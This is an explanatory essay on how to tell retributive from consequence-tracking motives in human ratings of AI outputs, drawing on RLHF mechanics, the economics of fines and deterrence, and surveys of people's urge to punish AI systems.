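# Experiments that separate retributive from consequence-tracking motives in ratings of AI outputs

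## What does it mean for a rating of an AI output to be retributive?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to score or compare the chatbots' outputs for training or evaluation. Developers then train the model toward the replies that raters liked and away from the ones they marked down. A rater may give a reply a low mark because of the harm it would do, which is a consequence-tracking motive, or because they feel that a model that writes such things deserves the low mark, which is a retributive motive. Psychologists who study punishment have designed experiments to tell these motives apart in people who sentence offenders. No published study seems to have run the full separation on people who rate AI outputs, so for AI ratings these designs are still largely proposals.

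Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid painkiller a feverish toddler can have. Reply A calls the parent an idiot for needing to ask, then gives the correct dose. Reply B is warm and patient, but gives ten times the correct dose. A rater judging by likely results would mark B down much more, because following A leaves the parent with hurt feelings and a safely treated child, while following B may put the child in an emergency ward. But a rater could easily give A the bottom score because they think its rudeness deserves it. The penalty, meaning how far a rating lowers an output below an acceptable alternative, would then be larger for the reply that did less harm.

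### How a rating changes a model

The usual way to change a model using ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two stages. Developers first train a reward model on ratings to predict how highly people would rate a new output. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward text that the reward model scores highly.

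Raters judge AI outputs in several formats. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), gives the example of translations that people scored from one to five stars, with the average used as the training signal. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train on rankings of outputs instead and keep scores as side information. In early work on the Claude models, raters compared two replies on an eight-point scale that ran from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Before training the reward model, the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal, chosen or rejected.

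A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns those choices into scores. For a prompt $x$ and replies $A$ and $B$, with $r$ standing for the reward of each reply:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of $A$ gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between rewards. In Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a toy version of such a model, adding the same constant to every reply's reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

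A furious rater and a mildly annoyed one who both pick reply B over reply A contribute the same label, which makes anger hard to detect in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of raters pick the rude but correct reply A over the polite reply B, which recommends an overdose. A reward model that fits this share exactly will score A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If indignation at the insult changes enough raters' choices that only 30% pick A, the model will score B higher by the same amount. So when the training data are binary choices, a retributive motive affects them only by flipping choices, and any further intensity is lost. Star ratings can record some of that intensity, because a one-star score given in anger lowers the average more than a three-star score would.

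The last step changes the language model. In REINFORCE, a simple algorithm described by Fernandes and colleagues, the update multiplies a reply's score by the direction of change that would make that reply more probable. High-scoring replies therefore become more probable at the expense of the rest. If the reward model has learned to penalize an insult more than a tenfold overdose, training will discourage insults more strongly than overdoses.

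### Where human ratings stand in 2026

People no longer supply all of this signal. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert recounts that human data was once the only source of reliable feedback, but that AI-generated data took over when models of GPT-4's class became good enough to produce it, because it was cheaper and faster. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other kinds of training alongside RLHF. One rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In the other, an AI judge assesses the reply on each criterion in a written list, called a rubric, and the results are combined into one reward.

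*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, in which raters give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, in which they score each dimension separately, and atomic rubrics, in which they answer yes-or-no questions. Holistic rubrics leave the most room for a retributive motive, because raters don't have to say why a reply lost points.

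Developers still use human raters, though. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the model's training text, which could include preferences from both people and other models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless rely mainly on human feedback, which it calls a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. This is in tension with the view that synthetic data is taking over, and public evidence can't settle the question. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

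Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the original rater's motives from the scoring. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for multimodal generation that starts from pairs of outputs already labeled with a preference. By default, the method generates five candidate rubrics for each pair, then refines or discards any that fail to recover the original label. This is a sensible safeguard against rubrics that an AI judge invents from its own biases. But if someone chose the winner of a pair to punish the loser, a rubric can pass the test only by reproducing that choice.

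### Desert and consequences

The contrast between retributive and consequence-tracking motives comes from the philosophy of punishment. Immanuel Kant, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, held that a court must punish a criminal only because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to some other good for him or for society. Jeremy Bentham thought punishment was itself an evil, worth inflicting only so far as it prevented a greater one.

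A rating of an AI output is retributive when the rater penalises the output because they think the wrong deserves it, whatever the penalty will achieve. A rating is consequence-tracking when the rater penalises in line with the harm the output causes or the harm the penalty would prevent, which requires estimating how bad and how likely that harm is. Both definitions concern the rater's motive, so a rating can be retributive even if a language model cannot deserve anything, just as people can get angry at a printer.

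Retribution in this sense need not be harsh. Retributivists hold that it is wrong to punish the innocent, or to punish the guilty out of proportion to what they did. A rater who takes only one point off for a mild insult, because they think that is what it deserves, still has a retributive motive.

Retributive ratings can also depend on harm, because many retributivists judge how serious a wrong is partly by the damage it did. A retributive rater may well punish an output more for an overdose than for an insult, and more for a lethal overdose than for a mild one. Finding that penalties grow with harm therefore does little to distinguish retributive from consequence-tracking motives, because both predict it.

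Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of putting human preferences on a measurable scale back through Bentham's hedonic calculus, on which everything in life could be weighed, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, whose rule for good decisions was to consider the probability of a good or evil as well as its size. Despite this history, the scoring pipeline is not consequence-tracking by construction. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and taste into a single number, together with the annotator's psychology and culture and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward.

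### Report, sanction and lesson

Calling a low rating retributive assumes that it is a kind of punishment, and the rater may not mean it as one. A rating can be a report of how good the reply is, a sanction meant to punish the model for what it wrote, or a lesson meant to teach the model what to do next time.

Developers mostly ask raters to report on an output's quality. Fernandes and colleagues define feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a score, a ranking or a comment. They note that people treat human feedback as the gold standard of quality for many tasks, but warn that reducing a complex output to one score may be hard and ill-defined. A report can be right or wrong, but it isn't a judgment of what the model deserves. The retributive motive in its pure form is found in ratings given as sanctions, although an angry rater can also let it distort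 a rating meant as a report.

There is decent evidence that people use rewards and punishments as lessons when they teach. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes a virtual animal-training task that tests whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as it can or to take feedback as a comment on the action it has just performed. These hypotheses make different predictions when a learner could earn praise repeatedly by returning to the same praised step, because a learner that only sought reward would keep returning. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and to a learner that was learning over time in another. Both experiments supported the hypothesis that teachers expect feedback to be taken as a comment on the action. Ho, Cushman and colleagues examine the same contrast in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*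 and reach the conclusion stated in the title.

People seem to interpret punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. Raters may think this way about AI outputs too, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the study used a virtual animal, which is quite different from a chatbot giving medical advice.

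If raters use scores to teach the model, a rater might give an insulting reply one star to mean "never do this", without believing that an insult is worse than an overdose. The score would be disproportionate to the harm, but its aim would be entirely forward-looking. A disproportionate penalty is therefore weak evidence of retribution unless the experiment accounts for the possibility that the rater meant it as a lesson. Training uses scores as rewards whether raters mean them as reports, sanctions or lessons. Lambert and colleagues point out that the term "reward" comes from the study of conditioning in animals.

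Designs borrowed from punishment research face a different problem because a rating can be an honest report. In a trial, the verdict establishes what the defendant did, so the prison sentence is a sanction, not a report. If participants still want a long sentence after learning that it will deter nobody and restrain nobody, retribution is a natural explanation. But if raters learn that their scores will never reach the model, an honest reporter will still give the overdose reply the same terrible score, because the reply is as bad as before. The unchanged score is therefore not evidence of retribution. An experimenter who borrows such a design needs to establish what score an honest report would give before counting any further penalty as a sanction.

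The courtroom analogy fits comparisons even less well. A rater whose scale has no midpoint must place one reply below the other, whereas a court can acquit or convict everyone. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives and that every reply in a comparison may be wrong, so losing a comparison is very different from being convicted. The "offender" is also hard to identify, because developers typically collect ratings on outputs from an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) or from a related model in the same family, and then apply what they learn to a later stage.

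### Why a harsh score, or the rater's own word, is not enough

Suppose a rater gives the insulting reply one star and the polite reply that recommends an overdose three. The rater may be punishing the insult. The rater may also have missed the dosage error, which is quite likely in someone without medical training, or noticed it but believed that a rude chatbot does more damage overall by driving parents away from correct advice. A rater who acts on that belief is tracking consequences, even if the belief is mistaken. The opposite scores are no easier to interpret. One star for the overdose could reflect the danger to the child, or a belief that the model deserves the lowest rating for nearly poisoning a toddler.

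Reading a single score more carefully won't separate the two motives. As a simplification, let the penalty be $P = aH + bD$, where $H$ is the expected harm, $D$ is how much the rater thinks the output deserves, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the rater gives to each. A single score gives one equation with two unknown weights, even if the experimenter knows $H$ and $D$. More scores don't help if desert is proportional to harm across all the outputs, so the experiment must include some cases where it isn't, as with the insult and the overdose.

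Raters' explanations of their scores are useful but poor evidence on their own, partly because raters learn from labelling instructions what counts as a good reason. Lambert recounts that OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT ran to pages on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. A paid rater who has read such guidelines knows that "it could hurt someone" is an acceptable explanation and "it had it coming" probably isn't. Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and a rater's explanation may simply repeat the instructions.

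Raters may also not know their own motives. In punishment research, the purposes people endorse have sometimes failed to match the factors that influence the sentences they choose. The experimenter cannot assume that raters have a settled preference to describe. Lambert and colleagues cite behavioural economists who think a "preference" may be little more than an indirect way to capture psychological predispositions, perceived norms and ethical duties. On that view, a rater asked about motives could give a tidy answer despite having only a mixture of these.

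An experimenter can learn more by changing a dissociating factor, which is a feature that should affect the penalty under one motive but not the other, and seeing how the scores change. In the painkiller case, the experimenter could keep the dose the same and make the wording more contemptuous. One objection is that contempt itself does some harm, so the experimenter first needs to know how large a penalty that harm would justify.

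## What would a rating look like if it tracked consequences alone?

A consequence-tracking baseline is the penalty a rater would give if only expected consequences counted. For an insult, it is the penalty that the insult's harm would justify. Economists' formula for a similar quantity, used for fines, is a good starting point, although training differs from law enforcement in ways that change the answer.

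### Harm divided by the chance of detection

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker measures the net damage of an offence as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender. If the authorities could catch and convict every offender at no cost, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence.

Of course, the authorities don't catch everyone. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the formula for this case, which they trace back to Bentham. Suppose an act would bring someone a gain $g$ and cause others harm $h$. The authorities catch offenders with probability $p$ and charge each one they catch a fine $f$. A person who weighs a possible fine at its average value will commit the act only if the gain exceeds the expected fine, so $g > pf$. Society is better off if people commit the act only when $g > h$. The two conditions match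 when $pf = h$, which gives

$$f = \frac{h}{p}$$

With a harm of 10 and a detection probability of 0.25, the fine is 40. Someone who commits four such acts causes 40 units of harm and pays, on average, one fine of 40.

The formula can produce very large fines for small offences. *On Law Enforcement with Boundedly Rational Actors* (Jolls, 2004) quotes a textbook example in which double parking costs other people 10 dollars. The fine should be 10 dollars if detection is certain, 100 dollars if inspectors catch one offender in ten, and 10,000 dollars if they catch one in a thousand.

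In *The Fairness of Sanctions*, Polinsky and Shavell (2000) distinguish two ideal sanctions. The "conventional deterrence ideal" is the harm divided by the probability of detection. The "fairness ideal" is the sanction people would find most satisfactory if it had no effect on the number of offences. They note that people tend to want sanctions in proportion to the gravity of the act. In their worked example, an act does 1,000 dollars of harm and the authorities catch 15% of offenders, so the deterrence ideal is 6,667 dollars, while the fairness ideal is 1,500 dollars. If detection became rarer, the deterrence ideal would rise and the fairness ideal would stay the same, so varying detectability is a promising way to separate the two motives.

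Polinsky and Shavell also count people's satisfaction or discomfort with a punishment as part of social welfare. The best fine in their example is then $3,946, a compromise between fairness and deterrence. That makes sense for choosing a fine that society will be happy with, but a baseline for detecting retribution has to leave out the satisfaction of punishing. Otherwise, a rater who punished purely for that satisfaction could match the baseline.

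### From fines to training

In the simple picture of training used here, a language model doesn't weigh a gain against the risk of a fine. The calculation has to start instead with the expected harm each time an output occurs:

$$H = Sq - B$$

Here $S$ is the severity of the harm if it happens, $q$ is the probability that it follows from the output, and $B$ is any benefit.

The probability of harm matters because the rater usually scores a reply without knowing whether anyone will follow it. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm from using it is $1 million. The expected sanction should be $1 million if the authorities penalise the owner for using the tank, or $10 million if they penalise only an actual spill. A rating resembles the penalty for using the tank, so it should follow the expected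 harm rather than the worst case.

Benefits are more contentious. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) subtracts only the benefits that count when calculating net harm, and gives a rapist's gains as an example of benefits that might not count. A rater similarly has to decide whether to count the benefit to a scammer of a well-written scam letter, which is very useful to them. Most replies are simpler to rate, because the penalty measures how far the output falls below an acceptable alternative, and the rater can measure both harms and benefits against that alternative. If the alternative to an insulting reply is a polite one with the same correct dose, the insulting reply has no extra benefit to subtract.

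It may seem that a consequence-tracking rater should also penalise common outputs more than rare ones. Whether this is right depends on where the outputs come from. Suppose that the model produces output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and that raters give each output a penalty $P(y)$ equal to its expected harm $H(y)$. Then

$$\text{average penalty} = \sum_y \pi(y)P(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)H(y) = \text{expected harm per reply}$$

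When outputs are sampled from the model being trained, on prompts like those that users send, a rater who tracks only consequences doesn't need to adjust the penalty for how common an output is. An output that is twice as common appears twice as often in the sample, so it already collects twice as many penalties. Doubling each penalty as well would count frequency twice. Since the sample accounts for frequency, training that lowers the average penalty therefore lowers the expected harm.

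A hand-picked dataset may not reflect how often each kind of output occurs in use. If a developer picks one insult and one dosage error, the dataset represents them equally, even if one is far more common. A developer who trains the language model directly on this dataset, or who adds up the scores to decide which fault to fix first, needs to weight each example by how often the output occurs in use relative to how often it occurs in the dataset. The rater's score itself can stay the same. A developer who uses the dataset only to train a reward model can leave the scores unweighted, because the reward model will later score outputs sampled from the language model, where more common outputs appear more often.

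Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insult does 1 unit of harm, and a dosage error does 200 if someone acts on it, which has a 5% chance of happening. The error's expected harm is 10, and neither output has any benefit, so the error's penalty should be ten times the insult's. If the model produces 1,000 insults and 300 dosage errors a year, the total expected harm is 1,000 for insults and 3,000 for errors. A hand-picked dataset with one example of each can reproduce these totals by weighting the insult by 1,000 and the error by 300. But if raters of sampled outputs took off 1,000 for each insult and 3,000 for each error, they would count frequency twice. Over a year's outputs, the penalties would total 1,000,000 for insults and 900,000 for errors, which would make insults look like the bigger problem.

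The ratio between the penalties determines which trade-offs training will favour. With penalties of 1 for an insult and 10 for a dosage error, a change to the model that prevents one dosage error counts as an improvement if it adds fewer than ten insults. If an indignant rater took off 5 for the insult and 3 for the error, training would favour a change that prevented one insult but added one dosage error.

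This calculation assumes that each insult does the same harm no matter how many came before it. Becker thinks it plausible that each additional offence does more harm than the last, and the same could be true of AI outputs. If the thousandth insult does more to drive parents away from correct medical advice than the first, recurrence should raise the penalty for each insult after all.

Frequencies are also hard to measure when outputs are rare. If the 300 dosage errors were spread over 300 million replies, a developer who read 10,000 replies at random would almost certainly see none of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. These estimates could supply the weights for a hand-picked dataset.

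Detection matters in training too, but for a different reason than in law enforcement. Suppose raters miss three out of four dosage errors and give those replies no penalty. If they take off 10 points for each error they notice, the average penalty for a dosage error is only 2.5. To raise the average to 10, they would have to take off 40 for each error they notice, which matches the formula for fines. The larger penalty makes up for the ones raters failed to give, so it works even if the model doesn't weigh its chances of being caught.

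*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a close parallel, training in which an automated checker sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. One correction uses the checker's error rates to produce a reward that is right on average, and another reweights the updates to the model. Both improved the models' reasoning under artificial and real checker errors. This is decent evidence that correcting for missed faults can help training, but the developer should make the correction, because an individual rater rarely knows how many dosage errors other raters miss. The correction also assumes that raters have some chance of noticing every kind of error. If they always miss doses in unfamiliar units, heavier penalties on the errors they do notice won't fix those replies.

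### The report baseline and the teaching baseline

A rating can track consequences by reporting harm or by teaching the model, and these lead to different scores. On the report baseline, the rater scores the expected harm, so a dosage error with an expected harm of 10 gets a penalty of 10, however the score is used. On the teaching baseline, the rater picks the score that would lead to the least harm from the model's later outputs.

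The baselines can agree when raters notice every fault in outputs sampled from the model, but they differ when raters miss some faults. A rater who is reporting harm takes off 10 for the dosage error, but one who is trying to teach the model, and knows that raters miss three errors in four, takes off 40 so that the penalty still averages 10 per error.

The report baseline and the teaching baseline differ most when a penalty can't change anything, for instance because the developer has finished training the model. The report baseline stays at 10, but on the teaching baseline the rater has no reason to deduct points, because no score has any effect. If a low score takes extra effort, perhaps because it requires a written justification, a rater who scores only to teach should not give it.

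Even when penalties do work, the teaching baseline often doesn't determine a single number. Polinsky and Shavell show this for laws that fine people only if they fail to take reasonable care. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 dollars of harm, a precaution costing 700 dollars would prevent it, and the authorities catch 25% of careless people. A fine of 4,000 dollars is enough to make people take the precaution, but so is any fine above 2,800 dollars, because the expected fine then exceeds 700 dollars. Much larger fines do no extra damage, because careful people never pay them.

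Likewise, if the model can always give a polite and correct reply, a teacher can take off 50 for an insult instead of 1 and lose nothing. This has limits because raters make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who might be fined by mistake can take excessive precautions, and a model trained by raters who mistook bluntness for contempt might become too evasive to state a dose. The ratio of 1 to 10 is a firm prediction only on the report baseline. On the teaching baseline, it depends on whether training has to trade insults against dosage errors.

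An experimenter should therefore tell raters whether their job is to report harm or to teach the model. Asking "how much harm would this reply do?" sets up the report baseline, and asking "which score would most improve the model?" sets up the teaching baseline. If the instruction is only "rate this reply", a gap between the score and either baseline could just mean that the rater was doing the other job.

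### What each motive predicts

The table shows how the penalty for an output is expected to change when a single feature changes and everything else stays the same. Intent means signs that the model produced the harm on purpose. Character means signs of a bad disposition, such as contempt, that add no harm themselves.

| Feature that changes | Report baseline | Teaching baseline | Retributive motive |
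|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: the harm would be worse | Rises | Usually rises | Rises, because the wrong is graver |
| Probability: the harm is more likely to follow | Rises | Usually rises | May stay the same, or rise if the reply seems more reckless |
| Detectability: raters miss this fault more often | No change | Rises, to make up for missed faults | No change |
| Recurrence: the model produces the output more often | No change | No change for sampled outputs; more weight in a hand-picked dataset | No change, unless the model seems like a repeat offender |
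| Intent: the harm looks deliberate | No change | No change, unless intent predicts later harm or the response to training | Rises |
| Character: the reply shows contempt | No change | No change, unless contempt predicts later harm | Rises |
| Penalty efficacy: the score cannot change the model | No change | No reason for any penalty | No change |

Raters give lower scores for more severe harm whether their motive is retribution, honest reporting or teaching, so varying severity alone can't distinguish these motives. To tell retribution from honest reporting, an experimenter should vary the model's intent or character while keeping the harm the same, because a rater who is only reporting harm has no reason to respond to either. Varying whether the score can affect the model, or how easily raters miss the fault, can help only to tell retribution from teaching.

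The way economists think about fines gives the intent row some support. Becker observes that economists who discuss harmful side effects "almost never mention motivation or intent", whereas lawyers and sociologists who discuss crime always do. He argues that the best fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement, so intent adds nothing. When punishments are costly, as prison is, premeditation and sanity matter because they help predict how far punishment will deter someone. A rater who aims to teach the model could care about intent for a similar reason, if they think a deliberate fault will respond differently to training.

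Character can matter for its consequences in much the same way. Polinsky and Shavell give two forward-looking reasons to punish repeat offenders more. The prospect of a higher future sanction discourages a first offence, and a person's record helps show how dangerous they are. A rater might penalize a model more for being contemptuous toward a parent because they think it is more likely to do something worse later. An experimenter would need to measure that belief before counting the extra penalty as retribution.

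The detectability row also needs care, because not all forward-looking penalties work by deterrence. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue that a prison term meant only to keep a dangerous person off the streets should last as long as the harm they would do outside exceeds the cost of holding them, so its length doesn't depend on the chance of catching them. If raters think of a low score as a way to remove a bad behaviour outright, they may ignore detectability without being retributive.

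### Putting numbers on harm

An experimenter who knows the right formula must still choose whose estimate of the harm to use. If a pharmacist puts the chance that a parent acts on the dosage error at 5% and the rater puts it at 50%, the expected harm is 10 by the pharmacist's estimate and 100 by the rater's. A penalty of 100 is then ten times the pharmacist's baseline but exactly equal to the rater's own. Jolls describes evidence that people judge events to be more probable when examples come easily to mind. In one experiment, people who estimated how many words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing" gave much higher numbers than people who estimated how many had "n" as the second-last letter, although every word in the first group is also in the second. A rater who has just read about a poisoned toddler might overestimate the danger of a dosage error for the same reason. The experimenter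 should therefore use the rater's own estimates to test motives, and the pharmacist's to test whether the ratings are accurate.

The harm also depends on who reads the reply. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses one seven-point scale for how likely a particular user is to be harmed and another for how severe the harm would be. Telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone gets the highest likelihood rating. In the painkiller case, a nurse might have a 1% chance of acting on the wrong dose and an exhausted parent a 9% chance. If they ask equally often, the average chance is 5%, but the expected harm is 2 for the nurse and 18 for the parent. Raters who picture different users will give different penalties for the same reply, even if they all care only about consequences. The experimenter can avoid this by describing the user.

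Ratings on a likelihood scale can't be used directly as probabilities. In *Safe for Whom?*, a likelihood rating of 1 means essentially no risk and 7 means that harm is virtually certain. Treating these ratings as proportional to probability would make virtually certain harm only seven times as likely as almost impossible harm.

Rating scales also limit the size of a penalty. If an acceptable reply gets five stars, a bad one can lose at most four. A rater who takes four stars off for the dosage error and wants to keep the ratio at 1 to 10 should take 0.4 off for the insult, which rounds to zero. If the rater takes one star off for the insult, the dosage error should lose ten, but it can lose only four. An honest rater might well produce this ratio of 1 to 4, so it isn't evidence that the rater has punished the insult too much.

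Fines have the same problem, because nobody can pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell show that when all kinds of offence are equally likely to be detected, the best fine rises with harm until it reaches the maximum and then stays there. Beyond that point, fines give people no reason to choose the less harmful of two acts. Similarly, if a reply that would cause a mild overdose and one that would cause a lethal overdose both get one star, training on those scores won't favour the less harmful reply. Experimenters who want to compare ratios should use a scale with no upper limit. Those who have to use stars can at least check whether the rater puts the replies in the right order.

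Existing harm scores for AI outputs are bounded too. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety risks, calculates the harm of a response as

$$\text{score} = H_q \times R \times \frac{E+N}{8}$$

$H_q$ is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. $E$ and $N$, each from 1 to 4, measure how executable the response is and how much new risk it adds. Responses that aren't refusals therefore score between 0.25 and 5, so the worst can count only twenty times as much as the mildest. The formula is close to the baseline because it multiplies severity by features of the response, but it has no separate term for the chance that someone acts on the response. Adding $E$ and $N$ is also a questionable way to measure consequences. A fully executable response with the lowest rating for new risk still gets five-eighths of the maximum for its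 hazard level, even if the user could easily have found the same instructions elsewhere.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a reasoning model to grade responses on a four-level scale that combines severity with likelihood. A response counts as high harm if its worst case is severe, or if moderate or severe harm is very likely. It counts as negligible harm if its worst case is mild, or if harm is extremely unlikely. Under this wording, a response with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe fits both the high and negligible levels. A grader could follow the scale and rate it high, even though its expected harm might be lower than that of a response likely to cause a moderate injury.

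Some harms are hard to put on one scale. Becker reports that official estimates of the cost of crime in the United States measured the cost of murder by the victims' lost earnings, and he notes that this leaves out the value society places on life itself. The invented numbers in the painkiller example also depend on a bold assumption, that one actual poisoning is as bad as 200 insults. Some raters will reject any such exchange rate and say that no number of insults is as bad as one poisoned child. These raters may still care only about consequences, but the experimenter can predict only the order of their penalties, not the ratio.

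Other faults may do no harm. Suppose a chatbot reads out someone's private diary to a stranger who forgets it at once, and the diary's owner never finds out. The harm count is close to zero, but many raters would mark the reply down because the chatbot should not have broken the owner's confidence. A rater can think a reply breaks a duty without thinking the model deserves to suffer for it, so the lower mark need not be retributive. One could count people's concern for privacy as a preference and add it to the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell do with fairness, which they assume matters because people want it. This will not satisfy someone who thinks duties bind us whatever people want. An experimenter can avoid taking sides by using controlled pairs in which both replies break the same duty, or neither does, so that a difference in penalty must come from something else.

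## Do people want to punish AI systems, and what do they think it achieves?

Looking for retributive raters is only worthwhile if people can want to punish a machine. Surveys suggest that many people do, although less than they want to punish humans. But these surveys mostly concern serious harm, such as war crimes, and a rude chatbot may not provoke the same reaction.

### Punishing without expecting it to work

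Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how aware it was of its actions and how much punishment it should get, on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

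Participants gave AI programs and robots an average punishment of 1.42, compared with 2.41 for humans. They rated the machines' awareness at only 0.54, so they wanted to punish machines that they thought barely knew what they were doing. But participants disagreed a lot about how much to punish the machines. The standard deviation was 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if answers had been spread equally over the four points of the scale. Many participants must therefore have chosen one of the extremes, and Lima and colleagues note that a significant number gave the machines no punishment at all. Retributive raters might likewise be a minority, so an experimenter should look at individual raters as well as the average.

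Before reading the story, participants assigned to a machine rated what punishing it would achieve, on scales from -2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would deter it from future offences (-0.75) or achieve retribution (-0.89), but they thought the machine could learn from its wrongful actions (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (-0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. If participants wanted to seem consistent, expressing these doubts first should have made them punish less, so the question order probably doesn't explain the contradiction. Lima and colleagues found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

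Participants rejected retribution as a purpose of punishing AI even more firmly than deterrence, so those who punished a machine without expecting to deter it were not necessarily retributive. Perhaps they felt the urge to punish but doubted that a machine could suffer in a way that would satisfy that urge. Lima and colleagues suggest a forward-looking explanation: punishing an AI could teach humans that an action is wrong without the drawbacks of punishing a human. The results are consistent with both explanations. Participants who expected punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution punished more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28, but these beliefs account for only about 12% and 8% of the variation in punishment.

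### Why it matters that people think AI can learn

Raters who think the model can learn from harsh scores are more likely to mean them as lessons. Participants' combination of beliefs also describes a model in training quite well, since it can change in response to a penalty without ever fearing one.

People with more faith that machines could be reformed did not punish them more (the correlation was -0.02). This counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that reform may be the crucial component of the desire to punish AI. However, the study asked about legal offences, and someone can believe that software learns while doubting that a court's sentence would teach it anything. In a rating task, the penalty itself is the training signal, so belief in learning could still predict harsher scores. An experimenter should ask each rater how much they think a low score would change the model,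 and compare raters who give the same answer.

### The retribution gap

Much of this research builds on a philosophical argument from Danaher's 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Danaher argued that when an agent causes harm, people look for a culprit to blame. As autonomous robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look to blame the robots or their makers. If neither is an appropriate target, people will still want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it, which is the retribution gap.

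Danaher thinks robots are poor targets for retributive blame because it requires a culpable state of mind, such as intending the harm or being recklessly indifferent to it. The makers are often poor targets too, because a machine that learns can behave in ways they neither intended nor expected, and because each member of the large team that built it has only a small share of the responsibility. He accepts that blaming the makers will sometimes be right, but argues that it gets harder as robots become more autonomous.

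Danaher's argument rests partly on the psychological claim that people are natural retributivists. He cites evidence that people see agency behind events that have none, that they punish violations of group norms even when this leaves them worse off, and that they respond to what offenders deserve even when they claim to favour deterrence. This is decent evidence about how people treat other people, but it doesn't establish that they have the same motive towards machines. In six experiments, Xu, Yu and Peng found that people had less desire to punish an algorithm than a human for discriminating (*Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, 2022). They attribute this to people's belief that algorithms lack free will.

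People could close the retribution gap by treating the machine as if it were a person. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher says this might satisfy the desire for retribution, but only by tricking people into thinking they have found someone who deserves it. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, goes further and argues that retributive intuitions can't justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. People should therefore take responsibility for those intuitions, and treat an urge to punish a robot somewhat as they would an implicit bias.

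Rating an output also lets people punish the machine itself, which they can't do through the courts. They can take stars off its reply immediately, but this may not be very satisfying. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them. In the first experiment that followed, people felt less justice satisfaction after punishing machines than after punishing humans. Two further experiments replicated some of these findings. A dissatisfied rater might stop punishing or might keep lowering scores in the hope of feeling better, and these reactions would have opposite effects on the training data.

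### Does deletion or retraining count as punishment?

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review the research on the public's desire to punish AI and argue that this research is too limited to show what would satisfy people harmed by AI. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes an AI, or a human in its place, but leaves the victims and the public unsatisfied. This differs from Danaher's retribution gap because people could be unsatisfied even if the law found someone who deserved punishment.

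Ungless and colleagues leave open whether people regard deletion, reassignment to other work or the loss of virtual assets as punishment at all. An earlier study of self-driving cars asked whether the engineer should be "punished" and the car "destroyed", as if these were equivalent. Ungless and colleagues point out that destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software. They also cite evidence that people don't see turning a robot off as inherently harmful, which suggests that deletion might not satisfy anyone who wants the AI to suffer.

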